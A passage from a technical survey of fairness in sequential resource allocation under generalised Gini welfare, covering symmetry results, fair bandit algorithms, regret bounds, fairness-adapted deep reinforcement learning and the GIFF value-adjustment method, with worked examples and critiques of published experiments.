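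The proof starts with any policy, such as one that gives two recipients expected totals of 7 and 3. Relabelling the recipients produces another possible policy, with totals of 3 and 7. The average of the two policies' occupancies still satisfies the balance equations, so it is the occupancy of a third policy, which gives both recipients an expected total of 5 and treats them interchangeably. With N recipients, averaging over all N! relabellings makes everyone's expected total equal to the original mean.

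Applying this averaging to a policy that maximises the mean gives everyone the same total, so welfare equals the mean whatever the weights. No policy can do better, because generalised Gini welfare never exceeds the mean and no policy has a higher mean. If the mean-maximising policy already treats recipients interchangeably, the averaging leaves it unchanged, so it was already optimal.

Planners who disagree about rank weights can therefore use the same policy when recipients are identical, even if one is utilitarian and the other maximin. The argument requires only that the welfare function be concave, ignore names, and equal *u* when everyone's utility is *u*, so it also covers the generalised means. *Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (Tu, Adulyasak and Delage, 2026) extends the argument to a platform with its own rewards, such as a taxi company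 that sets prices for its drivers. The planner can then maximise the platform's expected total reward plus the drivers' mean.

The number of recipients who get each action does not specify which recipients get it. If two of five machines at the same stage need replacing and the planner always picks the first two on the list, the counts are optimal but the machines' totals are unequal. Tu, Adulyasak and Delage therefore require the planner to choose the recipients with a random rule that does not favour any of them because of its label.

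### Replacing worn-out machines

Tu and colleagues tested several policies on two to five machines. A machine in operation either stays at its current stage of wear or moves to the next, and it remains at the worst stage until someone replaces it. Replacement returns it to the first stage. Each reward is 1 minus the cost, on a scale from 0 to 1. In one version, running costs grow exponentially with wear, and at the worst stage they exceed the cost of replacement. In the other, they grow quadratically, and replacement always costs more than a round of operation.

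The weights halved with each rank, and the discount factor was 0.95, so no score could exceed 20. Tu and colleagues used a solver to find the exact optimum and estimated the other scores from 1,000 simulated runs of 300 rounds each. Their method trains a neural network whose input is the proportion of machines at each stage. The multi-task version was trained on groups of two to five machines, and the single-task version on one group size. The scores for five machines were as follows.

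| Policy | Exponential costs | Quadratic costs |
|---|---|---|
| Exact optimum | 13.77 | 15.91 |
| Learned from proportions, multi-task | 13.28 | 15.86 |
| Learned from proportions, single-task | 12.96 | 15.87 |
| Learned without proportions | 12.83 | 14.73 |
| Whittle index | 12.47 | 15.86 |
| Highest immediate reward | 12.08 | 6.70 |
| Equal turns | 11.87 | 14.64 |
| Most worn first | 10.01 | 9.25 |
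| Random | 8.95 | 11.98 |

With exponential costs, the multi-task policy came within 4% of the optimum, while the Whittle index fell 9% short. With quadratic costs, all three leading methods came within 0.5% of the optimum. The Whittle index also did better with fewer machines, scoring 14.07 against an optimum of 14.19 for two machines with exponential costs. In further tests with exponential costs and 10 to 100 machines, the learned policies, including one trained on only 10 machines, scored higher than the Whittle index.

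The poor result for immediate rewards shows why the planner has to look ahead. With quadratic costs, running a machine for another round is always cheaper than replacing it, so a planner who considers only the current round never has a reason to replace one. The machines wear out and stay worn, and the score of 6.70 is about half of what random choices achieve. Giving the machines equal turns worked better but didn't take into account which ones were worn.

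These tests provide little evidence about how much efficiency is lost by being fair. The machines are identical, so the theorem guarantees that the fairest policy also has the highest mean. The score of 13.77 is therefore both the best welfare and the best mean total per machine. A lower score alone does not show whether the mean is lower, the expected totals are unequal, or both. The experiments show that the learned policies come close to the optimum on small problems, but testing how they trade efficiency against equality would require machines that differ.

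### Equal prospects and unequal results

Under the theorem, recipients have equal expected benefits before anyone knows their starting conditions. Suppose one of two patients has an early-stage illness and the other a late-stage one, and each patient is equally likely to be the early-stage one. Only one patient can be treated each week. Treatment gives 1 unit of benefit to the early-stage patient or 0.5 to the late-stage patient, and the stages never change. The three conditions hold because both patients follow the same process and have the same starting probabilities.

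The best policy treats the early-stage patient every week, so each patient expects 0.5 a week before learning their stage. By the theorem, this policy is optimal for every set of rank weights, including maximin. But the late-stage patient never gets treatment. If the planner instead calculates expected totals once the stages are known, the best policy under weights of 3/4 and 1/4 gives the late-stage patient two of every three treatments, and each patient averages 1/3 a week.

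This matters more for patients with a permanent condition than for machines, which all wear out and return to the first stage after replacement. Tu and colleagues suggest that a planner could treat patients as interchangeable with one another, and taxi drivers likewise. For patients, this requires that they have the same medical options and that the planner is willing to count a chance of having been healthier as compensation for being ill.

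### Recipients who differ

The theorem no longer applies once recipients differ, even slightly. Suppose a clinic visit yields 1.01 in A and 1 in B, and welfare puts a weight of 3/4 on the worse-off recipient and 1/4 on the other. Maximising the mean sends every visit to A, which gives a welfare of 0.25. Splitting visits equally gives 0.501, and the best policy gives 0.502. When recipients are nearly alike, the planner should therefore treat them as identical instead of maximising the mean exactly.

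When recipients differ more, the averaging argument still applies within groups of identical recipients. Relabelling the members of a group and averaging the results never lowers welfare, because the welfare function is concave and doesn't depend on who receives which total. The planner can therefore give every member of a group the same expected total and track only how many members are in each condition. With two types of machine, 50 of each type and three stages of wear, this leaves about 1.8 million combinations of counts instead of 5 × 10^47 joint states. The rank weights matter again between groups, because they determine how much of one group's total the planner will give up to raise the other's.

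## Learning the allocation while benefits are unknown

So far, the planner in the clinic example has known that a visit yields 4 units in district A and 1 in district B. A new programme rarely has such figures. It can learn a district's yield only by sending the clinic there, which means another district goes without that visit. If the first visit to B goes unusually badly, a planner who always follows the current estimates may never return to correct the estimate. Continuing to test both districts equally would give the planner excellent estimates, but they would never influence where the clinic goes.

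Computer scientists call this a multi-armed bandit problem, after a gambler choosing between slot machines with unknown payouts. They judge a learning rule by its regret, which here is the welfare it loses compared with a planner who knew the average benefits from the start. Some papers use total regret over all rounds, and others use the average per round. If total regret grows as √T, where T is the number of rounds, average regret shrinks as 1/√T.

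### Why scoring each round fails

Busa-Fekete and colleagues started this line of work for generalised Gini welfare in 2017. In their model, the planner picks one of K options each round and observes the resulting loss to each of D recipients. The losses vary randomly around unknown averages. The planner tries to minimise a weighted sum of the recipients' average losses over the whole run, with the largest weight on the largest average.

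An ordinary bandit algorithm can choose the wrong option if it is given only the weighted sum of each round's costs. Suppose a battery has two cells and two possible controllers. The first controller puts 1 unit of wear on one cell, chosen at random each round, and none on the other. The second always puts 0.6 on both. With weights of 3/4 on the cell worn more that round and 1/4 on the other, every round scores 0.75 under the first controller and 0.6 under the second, so the algorithm settles on the second. But over many rounds the first controller wears each cell by only 0.5 per round on average, so the second wears out both cells faster. As with Ann and Bob's weekly scores, scoring each round separately penalises differences that later rounds would cancel.

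### Small steps and forced trials

The algorithm of Busa-Fekete and colleagues keeps a running average of each option's costs and applies the Gini weights to those averages. It tries every option once, then chooses at random, with equal probabilities at first. After each round, it updates the averages for the option it used and adjusts the probabilities slightly in the direction that would most reduce the weighted sum.

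Suppose the estimated wear on cells 1 and 2 is (0.8, 0.2) under one controller and (0.3, 0.6) under another, and the lottery picks each controller with equal probability. The average wear is then (0.55, 0.4), so cell 1, which wears more, gets a weight of 3/4 and cell 2 gets 1/4. The weighted wear is 0.65 under the first controller and 0.375 under the second. With a step size of 0.1, the first controller's probability falls from 50% to 48.6%. Later steps lower it to near one third, where both cells have an average wear of about 0.47. Either controller alone would do worse. The first would score 0.65, and the second would score 0.525 because cell 2 would then get the larger weight.

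The algorithm also guarantees each option a minimum chance of being chosen, equal to the step size divided by the number of options. Without this minimum, a few unlucky samples could permanently remove a good option from the lottery. The step size shrinks as 1/√t, so the guaranteed trials of each option add up to only about √T over T rounds. These few trials are enough because the algorithm chooses the options in the best mixture often, which makes their estimates accurate, and chooses the others so rarely that errors in their estimates matter little.

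Busa-Fekete and colleagues prove that, with high probability, average regret after T rounds is of order 1/√T, up to logarithmic factors. No algorithm can guarantee a faster rate, even with a single recipient. However, the theorem holds only when T is "big enough", and the threshold depends on the unknown costs. With five options and five recipients, the proof's threshold exceeds 10^100 rounds, so evidence about programmes of realistic length has to come from experiments.

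### Gradient steps against repeated linear programs

A planner could also use the estimates to solve the linear program for the best lottery again every round. Busa-Fekete and colleagues compared this with their gradient method, giving both the same guaranteed trials. They generated random problems with 5 or 20 options and 5 or 10 recipients, gave each rank half the weight of the one before, and ran each method 100 times. Average regret approached zero under both. On the harder problems with 20 options, the linear program did better in roughly the first 5,000 rounds, but it took much more computation.

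The battery experiment simulated four cells. Each cell had three costs, for its charge level, temperature and ageing, and each cost was treated as a "recipient", making twelve in total. The planner repeatedly chose between ten controllers and observed the effects of a short period of random power demand. Both methods learned mixtures that performed much better than any single controller. The linear program again learned faster, but the gradient method again needed far less computation.

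The linear program is the better choice for a clinic that decides once a week, because this saving doesn't matter there and every early mistake affects patients. The gradient method suits a battery controller that must decide often on a small processor.

### Learning about recipients instead of options

Treating every possible allocation as a separate option becomes impractical when many recipients share several units. There are about 47 trillion ways to choose 20 recipients out of 50. But if each recipient's benefit depends only on whether they get a unit, the planner needs to learn just 50 averages.

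Pardeshi and colleagues use this structure in an algorithm called SWF-UCB. The letters stand for "social welfare function" and "upper confidence bound". As before, recipient i gains μi on average from one of the k units, and the recipients' chances of getting a unit add up to k. After serving everyone once, the planner repeats four steps:

1. Calculate an upper confidence bound for each μi, which is the average benefit observed so far plus a margin for uncertainty.
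2. Find the chances that would maximise welfare if every μi equalled its upper bound.
3. Draw exactly k recipients with those chances.
4. Observe how much the chosen recipients benefit, and update their bounds.

The margin in the first step shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of observations. With 50 recipients and a 5% risk of error, the margin is 0.54 after 100 observations of a recipient and 0.06 after 10,000. These margins are wide for benefits between 0 and 1 because they must hold for all recipients at all times.

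Because the second step is optimistic, the planner returns to recipients it may have underrated. Suppose the clinic's upper bounds are 4.2 for A and 1.5 for B, and the rank weights are again 3/4 and 1/4. A's bound is less than three times B's, so the planner equalises their estimated utilities by giving B 74% of the visits. The planner soon learns from these visits that B's yield is lower than 1.5. Once B's bound falls below a third of A's, it gives every visit to A.

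Under maximin, by contrast, an optimistic estimate of a recipient's benefit lowers their chance in the lottery, because the planner gives smaller chances to recipients who seem to benefit more. The planner keeps learning anyway, because maximin gives everyone some chance of a unit.

The third step cannot draw each recipient independently, because that could select too many or too few. Suppose two units are available and the chances are 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8. The algorithm takes two recipients at a time and shifts probability between them until one has a chance of 0 or 1. The first two have chances of 0.5 and 0.7, which become 1 and 0.2 with probability 0.375, or 0.2 and 1 with probability 0.625. On average, each keeps their original chance. The recipient left with 0.2 then gets the other unit with probability 0.2, and otherwise the third recipient gets it, so exactly two people are served every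 time.

### Filling chances block by block

The second step has to be fast because it runs every round. For generalised Gini welfare, Pardeshi and colleagues avoid solving a general linear program. They prove that some optimal policy ranks recipients' expected utilities in the same order as their benefits per unit, so the planner can sort recipients by estimated benefit and know in advance which rank weight each one gets.

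Starting with all chances at zero, the algorithm looks for the block of neighbouring recipients where a little more supply would raise welfare most. Within a block, it raises everyone's expected utility at the same speed, so those who benefit less need larger increases in their chances. Welfare then rises, per unit of supply, by

(sum of the weights in the block) / (sum of 1/μi in the block)

When someone's chance reaches 1, that person leaves the block and the algorithm chooses again. It stops once the chances add up to k.

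In the three-district clinic, the yields in ascending order are 1 for B, 2 for C and 4 for A, and the Gini weights are 5/9, 3/9 and 1/9. The rate is 0.44 for A alone, 0.59 for C and A together, and 0.57 for all three. With one visit a week, the algorithm fills the block of C and A, which gives C two thirds of the visits and A one third. The linear program found the same plan.

With two visits a week and at most one per district, the algorithm continues until C has a visit every week and A has one every other week. The rate is then 0.56 for B and 0.44 for A, so B gets the remaining half visit a week. The extra supply means B is no longer excluded, even though the weights haven't changed. The algorithm's running time grows in proportion to k × n, whereas even the compact linear program has n² constraints.

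### Confidence bounds on welfare

The bounds on individual benefits also bound the best achievable welfare. Suppose the planner is 95% confident that a visit to A yields between 3.8 and 4.2 and a visit to B yields between 0.8 and 1.2. At the upper limits, the best policy sends every visit to A and has a Gini welfare of 1.05. At the lower limits, the best policy is the same and its welfare is 0.95. The planner can therefore be at least 95% confident that the best achievable welfare is between 0.95 and 1.05.

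The proof needs only monotonicity, meaning that welfare never falls when nobody's utility falls. The ceiling holds because replacing the true yields with their upper limits cannot lower the score of any policy, including the truly best one, so the highest score at the upper limits is at least the true optimum. The floor holds because the policy that is best at the lower limits has a true welfare at least as high as its score there, and the true optimum is at least as high as that policy's true welfare. The planner doesn't have to work out how errors in the individual estimates combine in the welfare formula.

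These bounds hold at all times simultaneously, so a planner may check them every week and stop as soon as the answer is clear. Checking ordinary 95% intervals repeatedly would produce a false alarm much more often than one time in twenty. A health programme could run a trial until the lower bound on welfare exceeds a target, then adopt the policy with that bound.

The same method gives an interval for the welfare of any fixed policy. Pardeshi and colleagues suggest choosing one policy over another when its whole interval lies above the other's. This rule is safe but can require more data than necessary. With the yields above, sending every visit to A gives welfare between 0.95 and 1.05, and equal turns give welfare between 0.775 and 0.975. The intervals overlap, but the first policy beats the second by at least 0.025 for every pair of yields in the stated ranges. A planner can often decide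 sooner by bounding the difference between two policies directly.

### How fast regret grows

Pardeshi and colleagues prove that, when the rank weights sum to one, total regret after T rounds is at most of order n + √(nkT), ignoring logarithmic factors. The proof requires the welfare function to be Lipschitz continuous as well as monotone, which means that a change in utilities can change welfare by at most a fixed multiple of the largest individual change. For these weights, the multiple is 1.

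They call the bound near-optimal because no algorithm can guarantee regret below order √(nkT) when the objective is the sum of utilities. But when the weights sum to one, the utilitarian objective is the mean, so the lower limit is also divided by n. The bound therefore grows at the right rate with k and T, but it may be too large by a factor of up to n.

A planner can also have low regret without having found the right allocation. Suppose A's true yield is 3.1 and B's is 1, so the best policy under weights of 3/4 and 1/4 sends every visit to A. A planner who slightly underestimates A's yield, at 2.9, sends about three quarters of the visits to B. This loses only about 2% of welfare, because the two policies are almost equally good near the point where the best policy changes. But the error determines whether B's patients get most of the visits or none. A planner using rank weights should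 therefore check how close the estimates are to such a point before presenting the result as settled.

The tests simulated 50 recipients with random benefits between 0.1 and 1. For the Gini family, each rank's weight was 90% of the previous rank's, so the ten worst-off recipients had about 65% of the total weight. Regret divided by √T stayed bounded for runs of 1,000 to 256,000 rounds, as the theorem predicts.

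In runs of 10,000 rounds, regret rose with supply until there were about 20 units per round, then fell gradually to zero at 50. More units increase the welfare lost to each mistaken allocation, but they also leave fewer ways to make a mistake, and with 50 units everyone is served. Under maximin, regret fell sharply after 20 units, because welfare cannot rise further once the person who benefits least is certain of a unit. A second set of tests used weights that Pardeshi and colleagues describe as falling linearly, but the printed formula makes them rise with rank, so those results are not good evidence about generalised Gini welfare.

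All these results assume that a recipient's average benefit never changes and that anyone not served gets no benefit. Pardeshi and colleagues outline an extension to cases where people get some benefit without a unit. For example, mothers in a messaging programme may keep listening without a phone call. The planner must then estimate each person's average benefit both with and without a unit.

### Who pays for the learning

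Adding up regret gives a loss in the first week the same weight as a loss in the hundredth. This is reasonable when the same districts take part throughout, since those that lose from early mistakes also gain from later improvements. In a clinical trial, however, each round may serve a different patient, and the losses from exploration fall on the first patients.

Sarkar, Dutta and Chowdhury (2026), in *Price of Fairness in Bandits*, apply a generalised mean to the expected rewards of successive rounds. With K treatments and T patients, one per round, the best possible average regret has order √(K/T) for mild priority to the worst-off rounds, but √(K^r/T) when the mean's exponent is −r and r is above 1. With ten treatments and r = 2, reaching a given level of regret takes about ten times as many patients as with mild priority. Learning is slower because the planner must protect every early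 patient from a very low expected reward before it knows which treatment works.

### Unknown Markov decision processes

When allocations also change future needs, the planner must learn how the process moves from state to state. Mandal and Gan study T episodes of H steps in a process with S states and A actions. Each recipient gets a known reward between 0 and 1 at each step. They cover unknown rewards in an appendix.

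Their algorithm is optimistic about the transition probabilities. Before each episode, it considers all the probabilities that are plausible given the data so far, and finds the combination of probabilities and policy with the highest welfare of expected totals. It follows that policy for one episode and then updates the data. A state that the planner has rarely visited allows a wide range of probabilities, so it may look attractive until the planner has visited it more often.

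For generalised Gini welfare, total regret is at most of order H²S√(AT), whatever the number of recipients, because the welfare is a weighted average of the recipients' totals and its error can't exceed the largest error in any one total. For Nash welfare, the bound is nH^(n+1)S√(AT), which grows exponentially with the number of recipients n. Mandal and Gan also prove that no algorithm can avoid this exponential growth, because regret can be at least of order n(H/2)^n√(SAT).

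Most of this gap comes from the scale of the objective. Mandal and Gan measure Nash welfare as the raw product of the totals, which can be as high as H^n, while generalised Gini welfare cannot exceed H. With ten steps and five recipients, the maximum is 100,000 for Nash welfare and 10 for generalised Gini welfare. If each bound is divided by the maximum of its objective, the two differ by only a factor of n.

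| | Generalised Gini welfare | Nash welfare as a product |
|---|---|---|
| Highest possible welfare | H | H^n |
| Upper bound on regret | H²S√(AT) | nH^(n+1)S√(AT) |
| Upper bound divided by highest welfare | HS√(AT) | nHS√(AT) |

Dividing the lower bound for Nash welfare in the same way gives (n/2^n)√(SAT), which shrinks rapidly as n grows, so the bound no longer shows that Nash welfare is harder to learn.

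Taking the geometric mean instead of the product puts Nash welfare on the same scale as individual utilities, but it can make learning slower. Zhang, Deo-Campo Vuong and Luo (2024), in *No-Regret Learning for Fair Multi-Agent Social Welfare Optimization*, study bandits in which each option affects all n recipients. They prove that the best possible total regret over T rounds grows as T^((n−1)/n), compared with √T for the product. With ten recipients, halving average regret can take 1,024 times as many rounds, rather than four times as many.

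The geometric mean is hard to learn because it is very steep near zero. If nine recipients have utility 1, raising the tenth recipient's utility from 0 to 0.001 raises the geometric mean from 0 to 0.5, so a small error in one estimate can cause a large error in welfare. A bandit is a Markov decision process with one state, so the same worst case applies to Markov decision processes with unknown rewards. If every policy gives each recipient at least a tenth of the maximum utility, the slow rate no longer applies because no recipient's utility is near zero.

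In the model of Pardeshi and colleagues, by contrast, maximising unweighted Nash welfare requires no learning, because giving all recipients equal chances is always optimal. Learning to maximise Nash welfare is thus easier when each choice benefits only the recipients who get a unit than when it affects everyone at once.

### A smaller planning problem

Mandal and Gan's algorithm is slow for generalised Gini welfare when there are many recipients. Its planning step has a constraint for each of the n! ways to assign the weights to n recipients, and its running time grows as n^O(n). They suggest that a fast approximate method might exist.

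Chassein and Goerigk's compact formulation gives a fast exact method because it needs n² constraints instead of n!. The rest of Mandal and Gan's method carries over. They handle the infinitely many plausible transition probabilities by switching to the dual linear program, which has one variable per constraint of the original. With the compact formulation, the dual has about n² + HS variables, and the planner can still check its constraints by finding the most favourable plausible probabilities for one state and action at a time. The running time is then polynomial in n, as in their method for maximin and Nash welfare.

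Even with fast planning, the regret bound is of little use for large joint processes. The bound for generalised Gini welfare does not contain n, but the number of states usually grows with the number of recipients. Ten of the machines described earlier have 59,049 joint states and 11 actions (replacing one machine or none). For episodes of 20 steps, the bound on average regret falls below the highest possible welfare only after about 15 trillion episodes, even ignoring constants and logarithms. A planner who knows that the machines wear out independently needs far less data, because it is enough to estimate a few probabilities for each machine.

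## Training policies with deep reinforcement learning and adjusting existing ones

A linear program for a Markov decision process needs a variable for every combination of state and action, and many real problems have too many combinations. For example, a controller for the traffic lights at a junction with eight lanes might observe which lanes have a green light, and each lane's total waiting time and density of stopped cars. With four settings of the lights and only ten levels for each of the 16 lane measurements, there are 40 quadrillion states, which is more than any computer could list, and most would never occur.

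Deep reinforcement learning replaces the list with a neural network, a formula with many adjustable numbers. The network takes the measurements as input and might output a probability for each action. A training program tries actions and adjusts the numbers to favour those that work well. The policy network that Siddique and colleagues trained for such a junction has only about 5,800 adjustable numbers, so what it learns in one state carries over to similar states. But nothing guarantees that the resulting policy is close to the best one.

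Siddique and colleagues adapted three standard methods to generalised Gini welfare (GGF). Advantage actor-critic (A2C) and proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjust a policy directly. A deep Q-network (DQN) learns the value of each action and picks the one with the highest value.

### Weighting the gradients by rank

A2C and PPO are policy gradient methods. They estimate how a small change in the network's numbers would affect the expected total, then change the numbers in the direction that raises it fastest. With several recipients, each expected total Vi has its own gradient, and the gradient of welfare is their weighted sum:

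gradient of W(V) = Σi wr(i) × gradient of Vi

Here r(i) is recipient i's rank, counted from the worst off. The adapted methods repeat four steps:

1. Run the current policy and record every recipient's rewards.
2. Train a second network, the critic, to predict each recipient's expected total from any state.
3. Average the critic's predictions over the states in which runs began, sort the recipients by these averages and assign the rank weights.
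4. Estimate how much better or worse each recipient does after an action than the critic predicted, combine these differences using the weights, and make actions with a positive result more likely.

Suppose the predicted totals are 30 for district A and 10 for district B, with a weight of 3/4 on the worse-off district and 1/4 on the better-off one. After some action, A does better than predicted by 2 and B worse by 1. Ordinary training would make the action more likely, because the sum is 1 higher than predicted. The adapted method makes it less likely, because the weighted sum of the changes is 1/4 × 2 − 3/4 × 1 = −0.25.

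The ranks come from the starting states because the objective depends on whole totals. In the earlier flood example, A's visit during the flood counts towards its expected total, so the weights favour B once the road opens. These methods therefore directly optimise the welfare of expected totals. They can also learn randomised policies, which may be necessary for the best result.

### Keeping one value per recipient

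An ordinary DQN outputs one number for each action, its estimate of the expected discounted total reward from taking that action now and choosing well afterwards. It learns by bootstrapping, updating each estimate using the reward just received plus its own estimate for the next state. This does not work with welfare scores because the scores of separate rounds don't add up to the welfare of the totals, as in Ann and Bob's two-week example.

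GGF-DQN stores a separate value for each recipient. At a junction with four actions and four recipients, the network outputs 16 numbers instead of four. To update an estimate, the program takes each possible next action and adds its discounted values to the rewards just received, giving one total per recipient. It picks the action whose totals have the highest generalised Gini welfare and uses those totals, not their welfare score, as the new target.

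This procedure chooses the next action separately for each state that might follow, which can be too cautious. Suppose road conditions next week depend on a coin toss, so that the clinic can provide 2 units of benefit in district A after heads or 2 units in district B after tails. After either result, it could instead hold a joint session worth 0.6 to each district. With a weight of 3/4 on the worse-off district and 1/4 on the other, serving one district scores 0.5 and the joint session scores 0.6, so a program that chooses separately after each result always holds the joint session. But serving whichever district the clinic can reach gives both an expected total of 1, for a welfare of 1 instead of 0.6. Siddique and colleagues acknowledge that GGF-DQN maximises an average of welfare scores. Since this average never exceeds the welfare of the expected totals, they describe it as a lower bound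 on the correct objective.

GGF-DQN also cannot learn a randomised policy, and its values may belong to a different policy from the one it follows. Suppose either Ann or Bob gets one unit each week and the discount factor is 0.9. Each update includes the reward just received, so the values are computed as if Ann and Bob took turns. They settle at (5.26, 4.74) for serving Ann now and (4.74, 5.26) for serving Bob, which tie at a welfare of 4.87. But the state is the same every week, so a tiny error in the values breaks the tie the same way every time. One person gets every unit, and the discounted totals of 10 and 0 have a welfare of only 2.5.

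### Otters, traffic and computer networks

Siddique and colleagues tested the methods on three simulated problems, with weights that halve at each rank.

| Problem | Recipients | Utility | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species conservation | Sea otters and the abalone they eat | Scaled population density | One of five measures, such as action against poaching |
| Traffic lights | Four directions of traffic | Minus the waiting time | Which lanes get a green light |
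| Data centre | 16 computers | Bandwidth, reduced by the longest queue in the network | How much bandwidth each computer gets |

On all three problems, each adapted method had a higher generalised Gini score and a lower coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) than its standard version. The minimum density also rose in the conservation problem. However, average results got worse, with lower total density in the conservation problem, longer average waits in the traffic problem and less bandwidth per computer in the data centre. Siddique and colleagues describe the loss in the traffic problem as limited. Each result is an average over 50 training runs, or 20 for the data centre, where they tested only A2C and PPO.

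GGF-DQN did well with two species but poorly at the junction, where GGF-PPO had the best score. Every trained controller had a shorter average waiting time than a fixed cycle of lights. When traffic varied between morning, afternoon, evening and night, GGF-PPO again had longer average waits than PPO but a much higher welfare score. Raising the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.99999 made little difference.

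These comparisons show that training responds to the objective, but the tests included no exact optimum, so they can't show how close the policies come to the best possible welfare. Who counts as worse off also depends on the units. In the conservation problem, the scaling that makes otter and abalone densities comparable determines which species gets the larger weight. With 16 computers, weights that halve at each rank give the four worst off 94% of the total weight, so that test is close to maximin.

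### Controllers that act separately

One program made every decision in these tests, but a city might want each set of traffic lights to respond to its own sensors. *Learning Fair Policies in Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zimmer, Glanois and colleagues, 2021) extends generalised Gini welfare to groups of controllers with a shared objective.

Like the regional offices, separate controllers cannot apply rank weights without information about how recipients elsewhere are doing. If the junctions share their average waits, each controller can calculate the correct weights from those averages alone.

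### One network for many sets of weights

Siddique, Li and Cao train a single network for many sets of rank weights by giving it the weights as an extra input. During training, they sample many sets and reuse each recorded experience with different sets. Their basic method, F-MDQ, chooses actions by generalised Gini welfare, much as GGF-DQN does. FN-MDQ adds each recipient's past rewards to the state, and FNS-MDQ also chooses actions at random, with probabilities based on the actions' values.

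They tested the methods on species conservation, a grid with three kinds of resource to collect, and an online shop that chooses which of seven products to advertise. They compared the new methods with existing ones that learn many policies without aiming for fairness, including Envelope, on which F-MDQ is based. All three new methods scored higher on welfare than the existing ones, and FNS-MDQ generally did best.

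They also measured hypervolume, which is larger when the learned policies cover more of the possible combinations of good results. The table gives averages over five training runs, and each column has its own scale.

| Method | Species | Resource grid | Advertising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Envelope | 2.35 | 17.5 | 10.55 |
| F-MDQ | 2.22 | 16.9 | 10.45 |
| FN-MDQ | 2.34 | 20.4 | 10.51 |
| FNS-MDQ | 2.91 | 24.4 | 10.62 |

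Choosing actions by generalised Gini welfare did not improve coverage by itself, since F-MDQ scored slightly below Envelope on all three problems. Adding past rewards and randomness helped on the resource grid, and adding randomness helped on the two-species problem. The differences on the advertising problem are much smaller than the reported margins of about 2. Hypervolume also does not measure fairness, because a policy that neglects one recipient can increase it.

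Siddique, Li and Cao tested new weights of (0.1, 0.9), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.9, 0.1) and found that their methods kept the two species more balanced than Envelope did. This test is less informative than it looks. Rank weights must run from largest to smallest, so (0.1, 0.9) and (0.9, 0.1) are the same set. With (0.5, 0.5), the objective is the utilitarian mean, which does not favour balanced results. A stronger test would compare the welfare their methods achieve with new weights to the welfare achieved by a network trained only for those weights. The methods also work only when the planner chooses from a fixed list of actions, so they could not set the data centre's bandwidths directly.

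### GIFF: changing the values before allocating

A planner may already have a system that maximises the total and is impractical to retrain. In *A General Incentives-Based Framework for Fairness in Multi-agent Resource Allocation*, Kumar and Yeoh (2026) propose GIFF for systems with a central allocator. Each recipient, such as a taxi, reports a Q-value, or estimated value, for every action open to it, and the allocator chooses the feasible combination with the highest sum. GIFF changes the reported values before the allocator chooses, and needs no further training.

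For each recipient and action, GIFF calculates a fairness gain, which is how much welfare would rise if that recipient's running total grew by the Q-value and nobody else's changed. It then applies a correction, which compares this gain with the average gain if other recipients took the same action instead. The formulas are

correction = (own fairness gain − others' average gain) × (Q − recipient's lowest Q)

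new value = (1 − β) × Q + β × (fairness gain + δ × correction)

The planner chooses the weight β on fairness and the strength δ of the correction. Suppose β = 0.7, a visit is worth 2 to A and 1 to B, a week without a visit is worth 0, and the rank weights are 3/4 and 1/4.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Running total | 10 | 4 |
| Q-value of a visit | 2 | 1 |
| Fairness gain | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Correction | −0.5 | 0.25 |
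| New value without the correction (δ = 0) | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| New value with δ = 0.4 | 0.81 | 0.90 |

The correction moves the visit from A to B, because it lowers A's value for taking one that would improve welfare more elsewhere.

The correction is most useful when a recipient has to give something up. In one test, four recipients compete for a single job over 100 rounds. Whoever holds the job earns 1 unit a round, but each handover loses a round's earnings. If one recipient keeps the job throughout, the total is 100. Constant turn-taking gives a total of 50, while a few well-timed handovers give each recipient 24, for a total of 96. With Gini weights, the welfare of these three results is 6.25, 12.5 and 24. Without the correction, nobody hands the job over, even when β = 1. The uncorrected calculation ignores what the next holder would earn, so giving the job up has a fairness gain of zero,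 while keeping it always has a positive gain.

With the correction, Kumar and Yeoh found settings that led to well-timed handovers. For generalised Gini welfare, the effect became noticeable at around δ = 0.3, but when both β and δ were high, the recipients went back to constant turn-taking. Kumar and Yeoh stress that the method had no information about the number of rounds. However, they chose the settings by trying many combinations, so a planner with a programme of a different length should repeat the search.

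### What GIFF guarantees

Kumar and Yeoh prove that if nobody loses utility and the Q-values are exact, the separate fairness gains never add up to more than the rise in welfare from the whole allocation. For example, if two recipients tied at 0 each receive 1 unit, each separate gain is 0.25, because it is calculated with the other recipient still at 0. The separate gains add up to 0.5, but welfare rises by 1.

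They also prove that raising β never lowers this sum within a round. In an earlier preprint of the same work, Kumar and Yeoh (2025) note that this does not guarantee a rise in actual fairness. An example with three recipients shows how fairness can fall. The recipients' totals are 0, 1 and 1, and the weights are 5/9, 3/9 and 1/9. The planner can give either 1 unit to the worst off or 1.5 units to each of the other two.

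| Final totals | Units given | Sum of separate gains | Actual rise in welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 2.5, 2.5) | 3 | 3/9 | 6/9 |
| (1, 1, 1) | 1 | 5/9 | 5/9 |

With δ = 0, GIFF chooses (0, 2.5, 2.5) when β is below 0.9 and (1, 1, 1) when it is above. A planner who raises β past 0.9 to put more weight on generalised Gini welfare therefore gets an allocation with lower generalised Gini welfare. The proof also leaves out the correction, so it doesn't cover the settings that worked in the job test.

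The theorem also makes the demanding assumption that each Q-value is the amount an action adds to a recipient's total. An ordinary Q-value instead estimates all of the recipient's discounted future reward. With a discount factor of 0.9, a district that expects 1 unit every week has a Q-value of 10, although this week's visit adds only 1. GIFF would overestimate the visit's effect on the district's total unless the planner first subtracted what the district could expect without the visit.

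When recipients cannot share their values, the preprint suggests that each should assume the others' values equal its own. That may be reasonable for similar taxis, but in the clinic example, where a visit yields 4 units in A and 1 in B, A would greatly overestimate what B could gain.

Two more tests used real data but measured fairness differently. In a simulation of 1,000 shared taxis in Manhattan, GIFF gave a better trade-off between the number of passengers served and the variance in drivers' trips than an earlier method designed for ridesharing. One variant of the earlier method eventually made drivers' trips more unequal than they were with no adjustment.

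The other test assigned households to one of four homelessness services, using estimates of how likely each household was to become homeless again. Kumar and Yeoh repeated it for 38 ways of grouping the households, such as by race or family size. GIFF cut the Gini index of the groups' average risks by 60% for 90% of the groupings. Kumar and Yeoh also reported the increase in total risk. Neither test shows how well GIFF maximises generalised Gini welfare.

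### QFair: changing the probabilities of actions

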